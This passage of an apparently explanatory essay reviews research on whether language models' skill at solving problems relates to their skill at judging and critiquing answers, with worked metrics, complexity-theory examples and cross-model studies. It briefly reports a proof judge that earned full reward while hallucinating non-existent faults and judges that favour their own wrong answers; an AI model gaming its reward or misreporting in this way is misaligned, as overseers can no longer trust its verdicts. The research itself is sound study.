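# Do a language model's abilities to solve tasks and to criticise answers help or hinder each other?

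## Solving, judging and criticising: what is measured

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It can write a solution to a mathematics problem or, when given a finished solution, judge it or explain what is wrong with it. Developers combine these abilities by having a model produce many answers, having the same model or another one pick out the good ones, and then either showing those to a user or training the next version of the model on them. How much this procedure can achieve depends on whether a model can check more than it can produce. Researchers have mostly studied this question on mathematics, logic puzzles and factual recall, where the correct answer is known. Their conclusions often seem to conflict, partly because they used the same names for different measurements.

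Solving a problem, which researchers also call generation, means producing an answer, such as 408 for 17 × 24. A model can get a problem right on one attempt and wrong on the next, so solving is usually scored as the share of sampled answers that are correct. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimated this share by drawing 64 answers per problem from each model.

Suppose someone hands in this solution: 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 58, and 340 + 58 = 398. Judging it, also called verification, means giving a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" without seeing the reference answer. The right verdict here is "incorrect". A critique is a written account of the fault, in this case that 17 × 4 is 68, not 58, so the total should be 408. It may or may not end in a verdict. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, separated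 solving, judging and critiquing early on, and found no clear trend of models' critiquing ability catching up with their judging ability as the models grew.

It also matters whose answers the judge reads. In self-verification, a model judges its own answers. In cross-family verification, it judges answers from a different family of related models, such as Llama or Qwen. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, and they count the versions of a model before and after its final training as separate families.

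A judge can solve the problem itself and compare answers. For example, the quickest way to check whether 17 × 24 is 398 is to do the multiplication. Zhou and colleagues looked at the reasoning that judges wrote before their verdicts and found that judges tend to solve the problem first. This approach goes wrong when the judge's own solution is wrong. On hard problems, 39.1% of the verdicts that rejected a correct answer contained such a mistake. So although judging and solving are separate tasks, a model may use the same skill for both.

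### How a right verdict can rest on a wrong critique

Suppose a judge reads the solution above, objects that 17 × 20 is 360, and concludes "incorrect". The verdict is right, and a program that scores only verdicts would give it full marks. But the critique is worthless, because the judge objects to the one product that the solver got right and misses the error. Anyone who followed the critique would get 418, which is also wrong.

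This happens easily because there are only two verdicts to choose from, so a coin toss picks the better response half the time. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) contrast this with solving a mathematics problem, which has so many possible answers that bad reasoning seldom leads to the correct one. They tested models on pairs of responses and compared each model's critique with a human-written one. Among state-of-the-art models, 20 to 30% of correct choices came with a flawed critique, and for one small judge model the figure was 44%. On mathematics problems, they found almost no correct answers with invalid reasoning.

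The pattern is similar for single solutions. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people rate critiques from an earlier benchmark that graded a critique by its verdict alone. The verdict was right in 81.3% of cases, but 26.0% of all the critiques combined a right verdict with low quality. In that sample, 68% of the critiques with a right verdict were of high quality, compared with 78% of those with a wrong verdict, so a right verdict was no sign of a good critique. This conflicts with Wang and colleagues' finding that wrong choices almost always went with flawed critiques. However, the two studies used different tasks, and Wang and colleagues judged critiques by their likeness to a human's, while *RealCritic* used raters' opinions of their quality.

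Stronger models still sometimes reject invalid proofs for the wrong reasons. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 model-written proofs in undergraduate and doctoral-level mathematics and had experts mark which were valid and where the others failed. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs. The figure fell to 55.1% when its explanation also had to agree with the experts, so about a quarter of its correct rejections came with a wrong explanation. Across eleven models, the average drop was 12.3 percentage points. The share of valid proofs accepted hardly changed, which makes sense because accepting a proof does not require finding a fault.

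A critic can reject a solution without finding the error, simply by noticing that the final answer looks wrong. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes critics that approved every intermediate step and then declared the last one incorrect because the result differed from the one they expected.

Tang and colleagues propose grading a critique by the correction it leads to. The model writes a critique and then a corrected solution, and the critique counts as good if the corrected solution is right. The objection to 17 × 20 fails by this standard, as it should. But a model can ignore its own critique and solve the problem from scratch. Tang and colleagues adjusted their prompts and added a check to discourage this. Even so, because the score depends on a correct new solution, it will by construction rise to some extent with solving ability, which makes it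 harder to use the score to test whether solving and criticising are related.

### Four questions in one

To ask whether the abilities reinforce each other or conflict is to ask at least four things.

- Do better solvers judge better, across models? Here researchers score many models on both tasks and look for a correlation. A positive one is weak evidence of any link between the skills, because a larger model with more training tends to do better at most things.
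- Does one model judge best the problems it can solve? The model stays fixed and the problems vary. Difficulty is the nuisance here, since an easy problem may be easy both to solve and to check.
- Does training one ability change the other? This takes an intervention. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained copies of the same small models, some only to solve and others only to judge their own solutions, and then tested both kinds on both tasks. A change in the ability that received no training is called transfer. It can be negative, and it can run in one direction only.
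- Does a model's judging add anything to its solving? The model discards the answers it judges to be wrong, and the test is whether the remaining ones are better than the original lot.

These questions can have different answers. A model might judge an answer only by solving the problem a second time and checking whether the results match. Its judging then depends entirely on its solving, so the answer to the first two questions would probably be yes. But whether the judging adds anything depends on the problem, because this method favours whichever answer the model already gives most often. Suppose the model gives the right answer to a problem on 60% of attempts and one particular wrong answer on the other 40%. Both attempts will be right 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and both wrong 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so 69% of the accepted answers will be right, compared with 60% without judging.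 If the model is right on only 40% of attempts, judging lowers the share of right answers to 31%.

### Measures of judging, and two models that rank differently on them

A judge can fail by rejecting correct answers or by accepting wrong ones. A good judge has a high true positive rate, which is the share of correct answers it accepts, and a low false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers it accepts.

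Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers being judged. If 90 of 100 answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything without reading it is 90% accurate. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. The same judge then scores 50%, as random guessing would on average.

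The choice of measure can decide which judge looks better. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from safety testing in which 8.3% of responses broke the rules. One judge caught 76% of the violations and another caught 57%. The second judge raised fewer false alarms, so it had higher plain accuracy (90% to 85%), but the first had higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%).

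They also explain why Youden's J, the difference between a judge's true and false positive rates, matters. When a judge estimates how often two models are right, the estimated difference between them is the true difference multiplied by J. If J is 0.4, a real lead of ten points shows up as four. Balanced accuracy is the same quantity rescaled to (J + 1) / 2.

Balanced accuracy measures how well a judge tells correct answers from incorrect ones, but not how much using the judge helps. Lu and colleagues measure this benefit with verifier gain, which is the share of correct answers among those the judge accepts minus the share of correct answers among all answers.

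Two hypothetical models each answer 100 problems and then judge their own answers. Model A gets 60 right and accepts 54 of those, along with 20 wrong ones. Model B gets 90 right and accepts 86 of those, along with 7 wrong ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 100 | 60 | 90 |
| True positive rate | 54/60 = 90% | 86/90 = 96% |
| False positive rate | 20/40 = 50% | 7/10 = 70% |
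| Accuracy as judge | 74% | 89% |
| Balanced accuracy | 70% | 63% |
| Correct share of accepted answers | 54/74 = 73% | 86/93 = 92.5% |
| Verifier gain | 13 points | 2.5 points |

B, the better solver, is also the better judge on plain accuracy, scoring 89%, 15 points above A. But B is the worse judge on balanced accuracy, and its verdicts improve its answers much less than A's verdicts improve A's. All three results come from the same 200 verdicts. B would have scored 90% by accepting every answer without reading it. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) corrects for this by subtracting the score of a judge that always gives the more likely verdict, which leaves A with 14 points and B with minus one.

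B's gain is small for two reasons, and it helps to separate them. Write p for the share of answers that are correct. A little algebra then gives:

gain = p × (1 − p) × (true positive rate − false positive rate) / (share of answers accepted)

The factor 1 − p is the room for improvement, 40 points for A and 10 for B. If B judged as A does, accepting 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, it would accept 81 correct and 5 wrong answers and gain 4.2 points. So B's gain is 2.5 points rather than A's 13 mostly because B has fewer mistakes to remove. Only 1.7 points of the difference are due to B being worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

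A shrinking gain in stronger models therefore doesn't by itself show that they judge worse. There are also two reasons to be cautious about the balanced accuracies. First, B's false positive rate is based on only ten wrong answers, so changing one verdict would move its balanced accuracy by five points, and changing two would put it ahead of A. Second, the two models judged different answers. Zhou and colleagues found that strong solvers' errors are harder to detect, so B may have had the harder test. Comparing how well two models judge requires giving them the same answers.

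### The generator-verifier gap and its rival meanings

The generator-verifier gap is how much better a model's answers become when a judge, usually the model itself, selects among them. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formally defines it. A model produces many answers to a problem, and a judge's score determines each answer's weight. In the simplest case, accepted answers get a weight of one and rejected answers get zero. The gap is the average correctness after weighting minus the average correctness before. In the paper's experiments, each model generated 128 answers per problem and scored all of them.

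Song and colleagues point out that a model with 99% of its answers right can have a gap of at most one point, and that its few remaining errors are likely to be subtle. They therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each problem by the improvement still possible there. For the two invented models, a rough version calculated from totals instead of problem by problem gives 13 out of 40 (32%) for A and 2.5 out of 10 (25%) for B. A's relative gap is only about 1.3 times B's, while its absolute gap is about five times B's.

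Verifier gain estimates the same thing from only one round of verdicts. Lu and colleagues derive it as the limit of a procedure in which the solver keeps trying until the judge accepts an answer. It can be misleading when computed on answers pooled from many problems. Suppose a model always solves 50 easy problems, never solves 50 hard ones, and judges every answer correctly. Half of all its answers and all of the accepted ones are correct, so the gain is 50 points, but retrying would not solve any of the hard problems. The verdicts only identify which problems the model can solve, which is useful for knowing when to trust it but does not improve its answers. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by calculating the share of accepted answers that are correct for each problem before averaging. When the judge rejects every answer to a problem, they use the solver's overall score.

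Other papers use the name for different quantities. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the share of problems on which at least one sampled answer is correct, minus the share on which the judge picks a correct one. A large gap then means that the judge is doing badly, whereas under Song and colleagues' definition it means that the judge is doing well. For a model judging a single answer of its own, Davidson and colleagues subtract its solving accuracy from its judging accuracy. This gives A a gap of 14 points and B a gap of minus one, even though filtering B's answers by its own verdicts improves them slightly.

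Davidson and colleagues also distinguish kinds of gap by subject matter. With facts, the gap is between recognition and recall. A model may confirm that Paris is the capital of France more reliably than it names the capital when asked. With a computational gap, checking an answer takes less work than finding it, as in Sudoku. With an aesthetic gap, a model can recognise good prose but can't write it. There is no obvious reason for training to affect all three alike, so a result about facts may not carry over to proofs.

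### Two ways of training a model

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model examples of inputs and desired outputs, and adjusts its parameters so that each token of the output becomes more probable given everything before it. The outputs are worked solutions to train solving, verdicts (often preceded by reasoning) to train judging, and written critiques to train critique. Saunders and colleagues used human demonstrations for all of these and trained only on the demonstrated tokens, so the model learned to write the critique and not the passage or answer it was criticising. The model learns to imitate the demonstrations, so if a stronger model wrote them and training on critiques then improves solving, the improvement may come from mathematics in the critiques rather than from practice at criticising.

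Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model without demonstrations. The model attempts the same task several times, a program checks each attempt against a reference answer, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Chen and colleagues use a common version in which eight attempts form a group, and each attempt is weighted by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. If two of the eight succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from that task. In solving, an attempt is rewarded if its answer matches the reference. In judging, the model is given a problem and a proposed answer, and an attempt is rewarded if its verdict correctly states whether the proposed answer matches the reference, as checked by the program. Chen and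 colleagues gave the judge equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. Otherwise, a model like B could earn 90% of the rewards by accepting every answer.

Rewarding a judge only for its verdict leaves its critique unchecked. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports that a judge of proofs trained this way could earn the full reward for the right score "while hallucinating non-existent issues". Its remedy was a second judge that checks whether the faults named in the critique exist and whether they justify the score. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) instead multiplies the reward for the verdict by a score for how well the stated reasons match those of human judges, so a right verdict with none of the right reasons earns nothing. Kong and colleagues compared rewarding the verdict alone with rewarding the explanation as well, using the same 35-billion-parameter model. The first raised the share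 of invalid proofs the model rejected from 51.6% to 67.3%, and the second raised it to 72.1%. The test set held only 94 proofs, so the difference between the two amounts to a handful of proofs.

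## What theory says about whether checking is easier than solving

Checking an answer often seems easier than finding one. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require, makes this impression precise. For example, suppose someone wants to find two smaller whole numbers that multiply to 8051. If they divide by the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on), they fail 22 times before reaching 83 and finding that 8051 = 83 × 97. Checking that answer takes one multiplication.

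The difference grows rapidly with the length of the number. Confirming two 50-digit factors takes about 2,500 single-digit multiplications by the method taught in school, while finding them by trial division could mean testing divisors up to 10^50. Better methods exist, but no published method for ordinary computers stays fast as the numbers grow. There may be unpublished progress, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that AI companies had told US officials of discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use.

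Complexity theorists call a method fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length, such as the square or cube. The class P contains the problems that some fast method can solve, and the class NP contains those for which some fast method can check a proposed solution. Every problem in P is also in NP. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that whether the two classes are the same was still an open question in late November 2026. Most computer scientists believe that they differ, which would mean that some solutions are much harder to find than to check.

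A proof that P and NP differ would not show that factoring is one of the hard problems. Nor would it show that typical cases of a hard problem are hard, because a problem counts as hard if no fast method solves every case. Even if factoring is hard in this sense, 8051 is easy to factor because it is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). The proof would also leave open how much harder solving is than checking. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that P and NP differ at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that one standard problem in NP takes exponentially long to solve. He then raised it by a point when both companies proved an algebraic analogue of the claim that P and NP differ.

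The gap between solving and checking also depends on which way round the problem is posed. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a hash function, which scrambles a text into a short code. If the task is to compute the code, the obvious check is to compute it again, which takes as much work. Finding a text that produces a given code may require an enormous search, but checking a proposed text takes one computation. They add that the gap is a matter of effort, because a solver with unlimited time could run every candidate past the checker until one passed, and so solve any problem whose answers it could check.

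### When producing an answer is the easier task

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, compare solving and judging by imagining a solver and a judge that never make mistakes. If a question has exactly one right answer, the perfect solver is also a perfect judge, because it can answer the question itself and see whether the two answers match. Using the perfect judge as a solver is much less practical, because it would have to check possible answers one at a time, and their number grows exponentially with their length. So for questions with a single right answer, solving is at least as hard as judging.

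This reasoning fails when many answers are right, since a correct answer may then differ from the solver's own. Their example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one can turn it into the other. It is easy to produce two graphs that are not isomorphic, for example by drawing one with a single line and one with two. Checking whether somebody else's pair is isomorphic can take far more work. If both graphs have ten points and the same number of lines, the most obvious method is to try all 3,628,800 relabellings.

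Having many right answers always makes solving easier for a solver that can guess and check. If one answer in ten is right, random guessing needs ten attempts on average. The effect on judging depends on how simple the boundary between right and wrong answers is. For example, "name an odd number" has infinitely many right answers, but a judge only has to look at the last digit.

Producing can be easier than judging even for some of the hardest problems in NP. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route along a graph's lines that visits every point once and returns to the start. No known fast method can tell whether an arbitrary graph has one, but it is easy to produce a graph that does by drawing the route first and then adding other lines to hide it. *Complexity Theory of Randomised Testing* (2026) proves that choosing the solution first and building the problem around it is, in a sense, the only way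 to generate such objects quickly. Checking becomes easy again if the judge asks for the route along with the graph, so how hard an answer is to judge depends partly on how much supporting evidence comes with it.

Skill at writing critiques can differ from skill at both solving tasks and judging answers. Saunders and colleagues point out that people can tell cats from dogs at a glance without being able to explain why a certain photograph does not show a dog. Someone may know how to smile for a camera but struggle to say why another person's smile looks false. Finding fault with a poor plot, however, tends to be easier than writing a good one.

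None of these arguments apply to recalled facts. A model cannot work out a minor poet's birth year from the question, and to check the answer "1847" it needs the same stored fact that it would need to give the answer. Checking still has some advantages. The model may recognise a date that it could not have produced, or notice that the poet published a book in 1830, which would rule out 1847. But complexity theory gives no estimate of how large these advantages are, and the measured gap between solving and checking is different for factual questions than for mathematics.

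### A fast check that a model may not use

Matrix multiplication shows why the complexity of a task does not determine what a model does. The school method of multiplying two square matrices, which are grids of numbers with n rows and n columns, takes n³ multiplications. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a claimed product without recomputing it. To test whether A × B = C, the checker picks a random column r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C multiplied by r. Each of these three products takes at most n² multiplications.

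Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but someone claims that the second row is (42, 50). There are four possible columns r:

| r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 42) | error caught |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 50) | error missed |
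| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 92) | error caught |

A random choice catches this error half the time, and Freivalds proved that it catches any wrong product at least half the time. Twenty independent rounds therefore miss an error less than one time in a million. Correct products always pass. For matrices with 1,000 rows, twenty rounds take at most 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the school method.

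A language model judging a matrix product may never use this test. It may instead multiply the matrices again, like the judges in Zhou and colleagues' study, and judging then takes as much computation as solving. Complexity theory describes the best possible method, which a model may not have learned.

Chandak and colleagues illustrate the difference with tests of Qwen models of several sizes on hard competition mathematics and MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten options each. In one condition, the models answered without seeing the options. In another, they judged each option separately and passed a question only if they accepted the right option and rejected all the others. The two scores were close, and the smaller models did worse at judging than at answering, even though judging should have the advantage when only one answer is right. The scoring explains part of this, because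 a judge that independently gets each verdict right 95% of the time would pass only 60% of ten-option questions.

### Why it can pay to train a judge first

Since models learn their methods from examples, it also matters how many examples each ability takes to learn. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explain a puzzle about training on human preferences. The data are pairs of responses to the same request, labelled to show which one people preferred. Developers can train the generator directly on these pairs, making the preferred responses more probable and the others less so. Or they can take a longer route and first use the pairs to train a reward model, a judge that scores each response. The generator then writes new responses and learns from their scores.

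Training a reward model on preference pairs and then using it to train the generator usually works better than training the generator directly on the pairs. This is odd because the reward model has no information about people's preferences beyond the pairs. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same result if training finds the exact optimum and every possible reward model corresponds to a possible generator and vice versa.

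Their explanation is that a good judge is often simpler than a good generator, and that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples. In a maze, for example, a judge of routes only has to learn that a good route reaches the exit without passing through a wall, while a generator has to learn which way to turn at every junction. When developers train a judge first, they narrow the search to generators that do well by some simple standard, whereas direct training has to search through all generators.

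Swamy and colleagues tested this by training Pythia models, a family of small open models, to summarise posts. Both routes used the same pairs, starting model and training algorithm. On the longer route, the generator wrote 25 summaries of each post and learned from the ones the reward model ranked highest and lowest. GPT-4o judged the results, and the longer route won by 10 to 12 percentage points. This lead stayed roughly constant as the researchers varied the number of preference pairs. A reward model much smaller than the generator selected summaries almost as well as one of the same size, which suggests that summaries are fairly simple to judge.

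If the explanation is right, the longer route's advantage should vanish when judging is no simpler than generating. The researchers tested this in two ways. They first limited summaries to two words, which left the generator hardly any planning to learn, and the advantage shrank to about one point at most. They then replaced the preferences with a score called ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many of a summary's words appear in the same order in a human-written one. A judge that predicts this score has to store the human summaries, and a generator with access to that store could copy them out. In this test, the longer route gave no improvement. This resembles answering factual questions, where the judge and the solver need the same stored information.

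These two results are the best evidence for the explanation, because it predicted them in advance and several rival explanations do not predict them. They are not conclusive, though. Two-word summaries may leave less room for improvement, and the preferences for them came from GPT-4o rather than people. The ROUGE-L test is less open to the first doubt, since a further round of direct training still raised the score slightly. Both tests used small models on a single task. They show that a judge can help to train a solver, but because the judge was a separate network, they do not show whether one model's own judging and solving support each other.

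### Learning to judge without learning to solve

A generator can also act as its own reward model. After training on preference pairs, it scores a response by how much more probable that response has become:

score = β × ln(probability now / probability before training)

Here β is a fixed positive number and ln is the natural logarithm. Researchers call this an implicit reward model. It tends to rank new responses less accurately than an explicit reward model, which adds a small scoring layer to the network. Swamy and colleagues also found this, and they argue that learning to score through the generator's own probabilities amounts to learning the generator, which is the harder task.

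Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that a model can learn to judge in this way without learning to solve, because the score depends on the relative change in a response's probability, while solving depends on the probability itself. Suppose a model has a one in a billion chance of producing any right answer to a problem, and training multiplies the probability of each right answer by 2.7 while reducing all the others very slightly to compensate. Every right answer now scores higher than every wrong one by about β, so the model ranks any such pair correctly, but its chance of solving the problem is still less than three in a billion. In general, a model can separate right from wrong by a margin δ even if the total probability of right answers grows by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β).

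The theorem shows that such a model can exist, but not that training would produce one. To test this, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on Hamiltonian cycles. Each prompt described a graph with at least one such cycle, and each pair of responses gave two orderings of the graph's points, only one of which formed a cycle. The implicit reward model picked the right ordering in 99.3% of new pairs, slightly more often than the explicit one, which did so in 98.0%. But when the researchers had the implicit model generate cycles, it produced no correct ones, even for graphs it had seen in training.

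This is a clear example of judging without solving, but the conditions made judging easier. Checking an ordering only requires looking up whether each point has a line to the next, and a single missing line makes the ordering wrong. The model also compared two responses, which is easier than judging one alone and can sometimes be done without seeing the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to answer a two-option test of truthfulness from the options alone, and it was right 83% of the time. The responses here are less likely to reveal which is correct without the question, because both were orderings of the same points.

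Razin and colleagues instead attribute the weakness of implicit reward models to their sensitivity to wording. Raising the score of one response may not raise the score of another with the same meaning but different wording, and may even lower it. In their experiments, implicit reward models performed worse than explicit ones on paraphrased or translated responses. Their dispute with Swamy and colleagues is therefore about why one kind of judge performs badly. It doesn't settle whether judging is often simpler to learn than solving, though the Hamiltonian experiment, if anything, suggests that it is.

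### Learning to create and learning to appreciate

Learning theorists began to study a more abstract version of this contrast in the 1990s. They asked when a learner that sees samples from an unknown source can learn to produce similar ones, and when it can learn to evaluate them, meaning to state how probable a given sample is. According to the review *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (Tewari, 2025), Kearns and colleagues found a family of sources for which a learner can efficiently learn to produce samples but not to evaluate them. *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* (Naor, 1996) describes a family for which the reverse is true. Both results rest on cryptographic assumptions.

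Digital signatures are an example of how checking can be easier than solving. Anyone can use a published key to check whether a signature is genuine, but producing one takes a secret key. Seeing thousands of signed messages does not help a forger sign a new one.

Tewari notes that a language model that writes one token at a time can also compute the probability of any text, whereas some image generators can produce pictures but cannot compute how probable a given picture is. But a probable answer may be wrong, so this ability alone does not enable a language model to judge whether an answer is correct.

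David Xiao's *Learning to Create Is as Hard as Learning to Appreciate* (2010) comes closer to judging, because appreciation there means sorting examples into two classes. Xiao proved that if learning to appreciate is hard in general, so is learning to create, which means that a general method for learning to create would also give a way to learn to appreciate. This is compatible with the example from Kearns and colleagues, which concerns one specially constructed family, because Xiao's theorem is about methods that work for all sources of a very broad kind.

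*PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) studies a version that looks more like training a language model. The learner sees only valid examples, such as Python programs that compile, and must produce new ones spread evenly over everything valid. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the learner almost always comes close to the target.

Learning to produce valid examples can be easy even when one demanding form of judging is hard. In a construction that proves this, the valid examples have a numerical order, and each contains the information needed to compute all the later ones but none of the earlier ones. A learner that sees a random selection can compute nearly all the rest from the earliest one it has seen, so it soon learns to produce valid examples. But if the learner has to predict the label of each new example, an opponent can keep it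 making wrong predictions by presenting the examples from last to first. The result relies on this hostile order. A learner can efficiently learn to judge a closely related family from random examples, so this is not a case of being able to produce valid examples without being able to judge them.

Kalavasis and colleagues also prove a separation in the opposite direction, using a construction found by GPT-6 Astra. If a certain kind of digital signature is secure, there are sets of valid strings for which a learner can efficiently find a rule that fits labelled examples, and can efficiently sample from any rule once it is written down, yet no efficient method learns to produce valid strings from valid examples. One obstacle is that valid strings may be extremely rare. A judge that rejects everything is then almost always right but gives no help in producing a valid one. Neither separation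 comes from a shortage of information. The same researchers prove that, with unlimited computing time, a modest number of examples is enough to learn to produce valid strings, just as unlimited time would let a solver find anything it can check.

In theory, a model could judge answers to problems it cannot solve, or solve problems whose answers it cannot judge. Theory can show which of these is possible for a given task, but we need experiments on trained models to find out which methods a particular network will learn, and whether practice at solving or judging will improve or damage the other ability.

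## Comparisons across models: do better solvers judge better?

Researchers who test many models on both solving and judging summarise the result with a correlation coefficient, r. It is 1 if the two scores rise together along a straight line and 0 if there is no linear trend. Spearman's coefficient applies the same measure to the models' rankings instead of their scores.

An early study, *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023), collected about 3,000 answers to problems in mathematics, programming and question answering, and had models analyse each answer for flaws before giving a verdict. Only large models did noticeably better than guessing. Verdicts were also less accurate on questions where the model was uncertain, meaning that its own repeated answers were split between two alternatives.

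### Judges that compare their own answers with a rival's

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models attempted competition mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and short programming tasks (MBPP+). Each model then judged its own answers against those of seven fixed opponents, ranging from the small Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o, without seeing which model wrote which answer. Models that solved tasks more accurately also tended to judge more accurately, with correlations of 0.795 on MATH500, 0.708 on MMLU and 0.899 on MBPP+.

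The researchers showed every pair in both orders, because judges tend to favour one position. They counted only pairs with exactly one correct answer, so a judge could not score by choosing the more polished of two correct answers.

But one answer in every pair was the judge's own, so solving and judging scores can correlate strongly even if none of the models has any ability to judge. Suppose a judge always picks its own answer, it solves 80% of problems, its opponent solves 40%, and their successes are independent. Only the judge is right on 48% of problems (0.8 × 0.6) and only the opponent on 8% (0.2 × 0.4), so the judge picks the right answer in 86% of the pairs with exactly one right answer. A judge that follows the same rule against the same opponent but solves only 20% of problems scores 27%.

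The detailed results suggest that something like this happened. Qwen2.5-72B was the best judge on MATH500, with 92.4% accuracy. Yet when its own answer was wrong and the opponent's was right, it chose its own 86.2% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, a much worse judge overall (66.9%), did so only 29.5% of the time. Strong models are seldom wrong on problems that a weak opponent gets right, so the figure for Qwen2.5-72B is probably based on a small number of hard problems. The judges also had to give their verdict in a single token. Letting them reason first reduced Qwen2.5-7B's rate of wrongly preferring its own answer from 56.9% to 19.3%, but Qwen2.5-32B's only from 71.0% to 56.2%.

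The choice of opponent can even reverse the trend. These are the judging accuracies of four Qwen2.5 models on MMLU:

| Judge | Against Mistral-7B | Against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.9% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.0% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 87.9% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.8% | 60.4% |

The larger models judged better than the smaller ones when the opponent was weak, but worse when it was GPT-4o. This is probably because a weak model's own answer is usually the wrong one, so siding with GPT-4o works well for it and less well for a strong model. The choice of opponent doesn't fully explain the correlation, though. On MATH500, the largest Qwen model scored 76.4% and the 7-billion-parameter one 60.6%, even with GPT-4o as the opponent.

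### Ranking models by how well they judge

Most requests to a chatbot have no reference answer. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) asked whether the models that write the best responses to such requests are also best at choosing the better of two responses. "Alignment" here means how well a model follows instructions and gives responses that people like.

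GPT-4o marked 15 models on two tests, one of writing responses and one of judging them. A model's writing score was how often GPT-4o preferred its response to one from an older version of GPT-4. Its judging score was how often it agreed with GPT-4o about which of two responses was better, corrected for chance agreement. The two resulting rankings of the models had a Spearman correlation of 0.839 on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 fairly open-ended requests, and 0.971 on Arena-Hard, which has 500 harder and more technical ones.

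These figures exclude more than half of the pairs. Liu and colleagues showed GPT-4o each pair in both orders and discarded those on which its choice changed. With those pairs included, the correlations fall to 0.743 and 0.793. It makes sense to drop cases in which GPT-4o was more or less guessing, but the figure of 0.971 then describes only clear-cut cases.

GPT-4o also marked both tests, so a model with similar preferences would do well on both. The researchers therefore built a judging test from 2,671 of the Arena-Hard pairs and compared 23 models' results with their scores on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes. The correlation was 0.856 with GPT-4o's choices as the answer key and 0.885 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The link therefore still holds when people rate the responses, although it is weaker than the earlier 0.971. Individual models' rankings did depend on whose preferences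 set the answer key, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranking tenth as a judge under GPT-4o's key and first under Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

Liu and colleagues warn that training a model specifically to judge could raise its rank on their test without improving its responses much. If they are right, the correlation partly reflects how developers currently train models, and different training could break it.

### Fifteen models, each as solver and judge

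The most thorough comparison, by Zhou and colleagues, used 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, and 12 benchmarks containing 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 questions that test reasoning in ordinary language. Each model judged answers from all 15, including itself. For each problem and solver, the judges read eight answers, four right and four wrong if the solver had produced enough of each. Each judge's score was its balanced accuracy.

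This design avoids two of the problems above. Only one in fifteen solvers was the judge itself, so favouring its own answers could not help it much. A judge also could not do well merely because most answers were correct.

Better solvers were still clearly better judges. Averaged over all problems, the relationship was close to a straight line in mathematics and knowledge, and somewhat less so in reasoning. It looked different once Zhou and colleagues sorted the problems by difficulty, which they measured by the average share of right answers across all the models:

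- On medium problems, where models were right 40 to 50% of the time, the relationship was nearly linear, with r above 0.9.
- On hard problems, where they were right 10 to 30% of the time, solving ability made little difference. In mathematics, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65% after some initial gains. In the other two subjects it hardly rose at all.
- On easy problems, where they were right 80 to 90% of the time, judging improved steadily up to a threshold. Among models that solved more than about 90% of these problems, small differences in solving went with large differences in judging.

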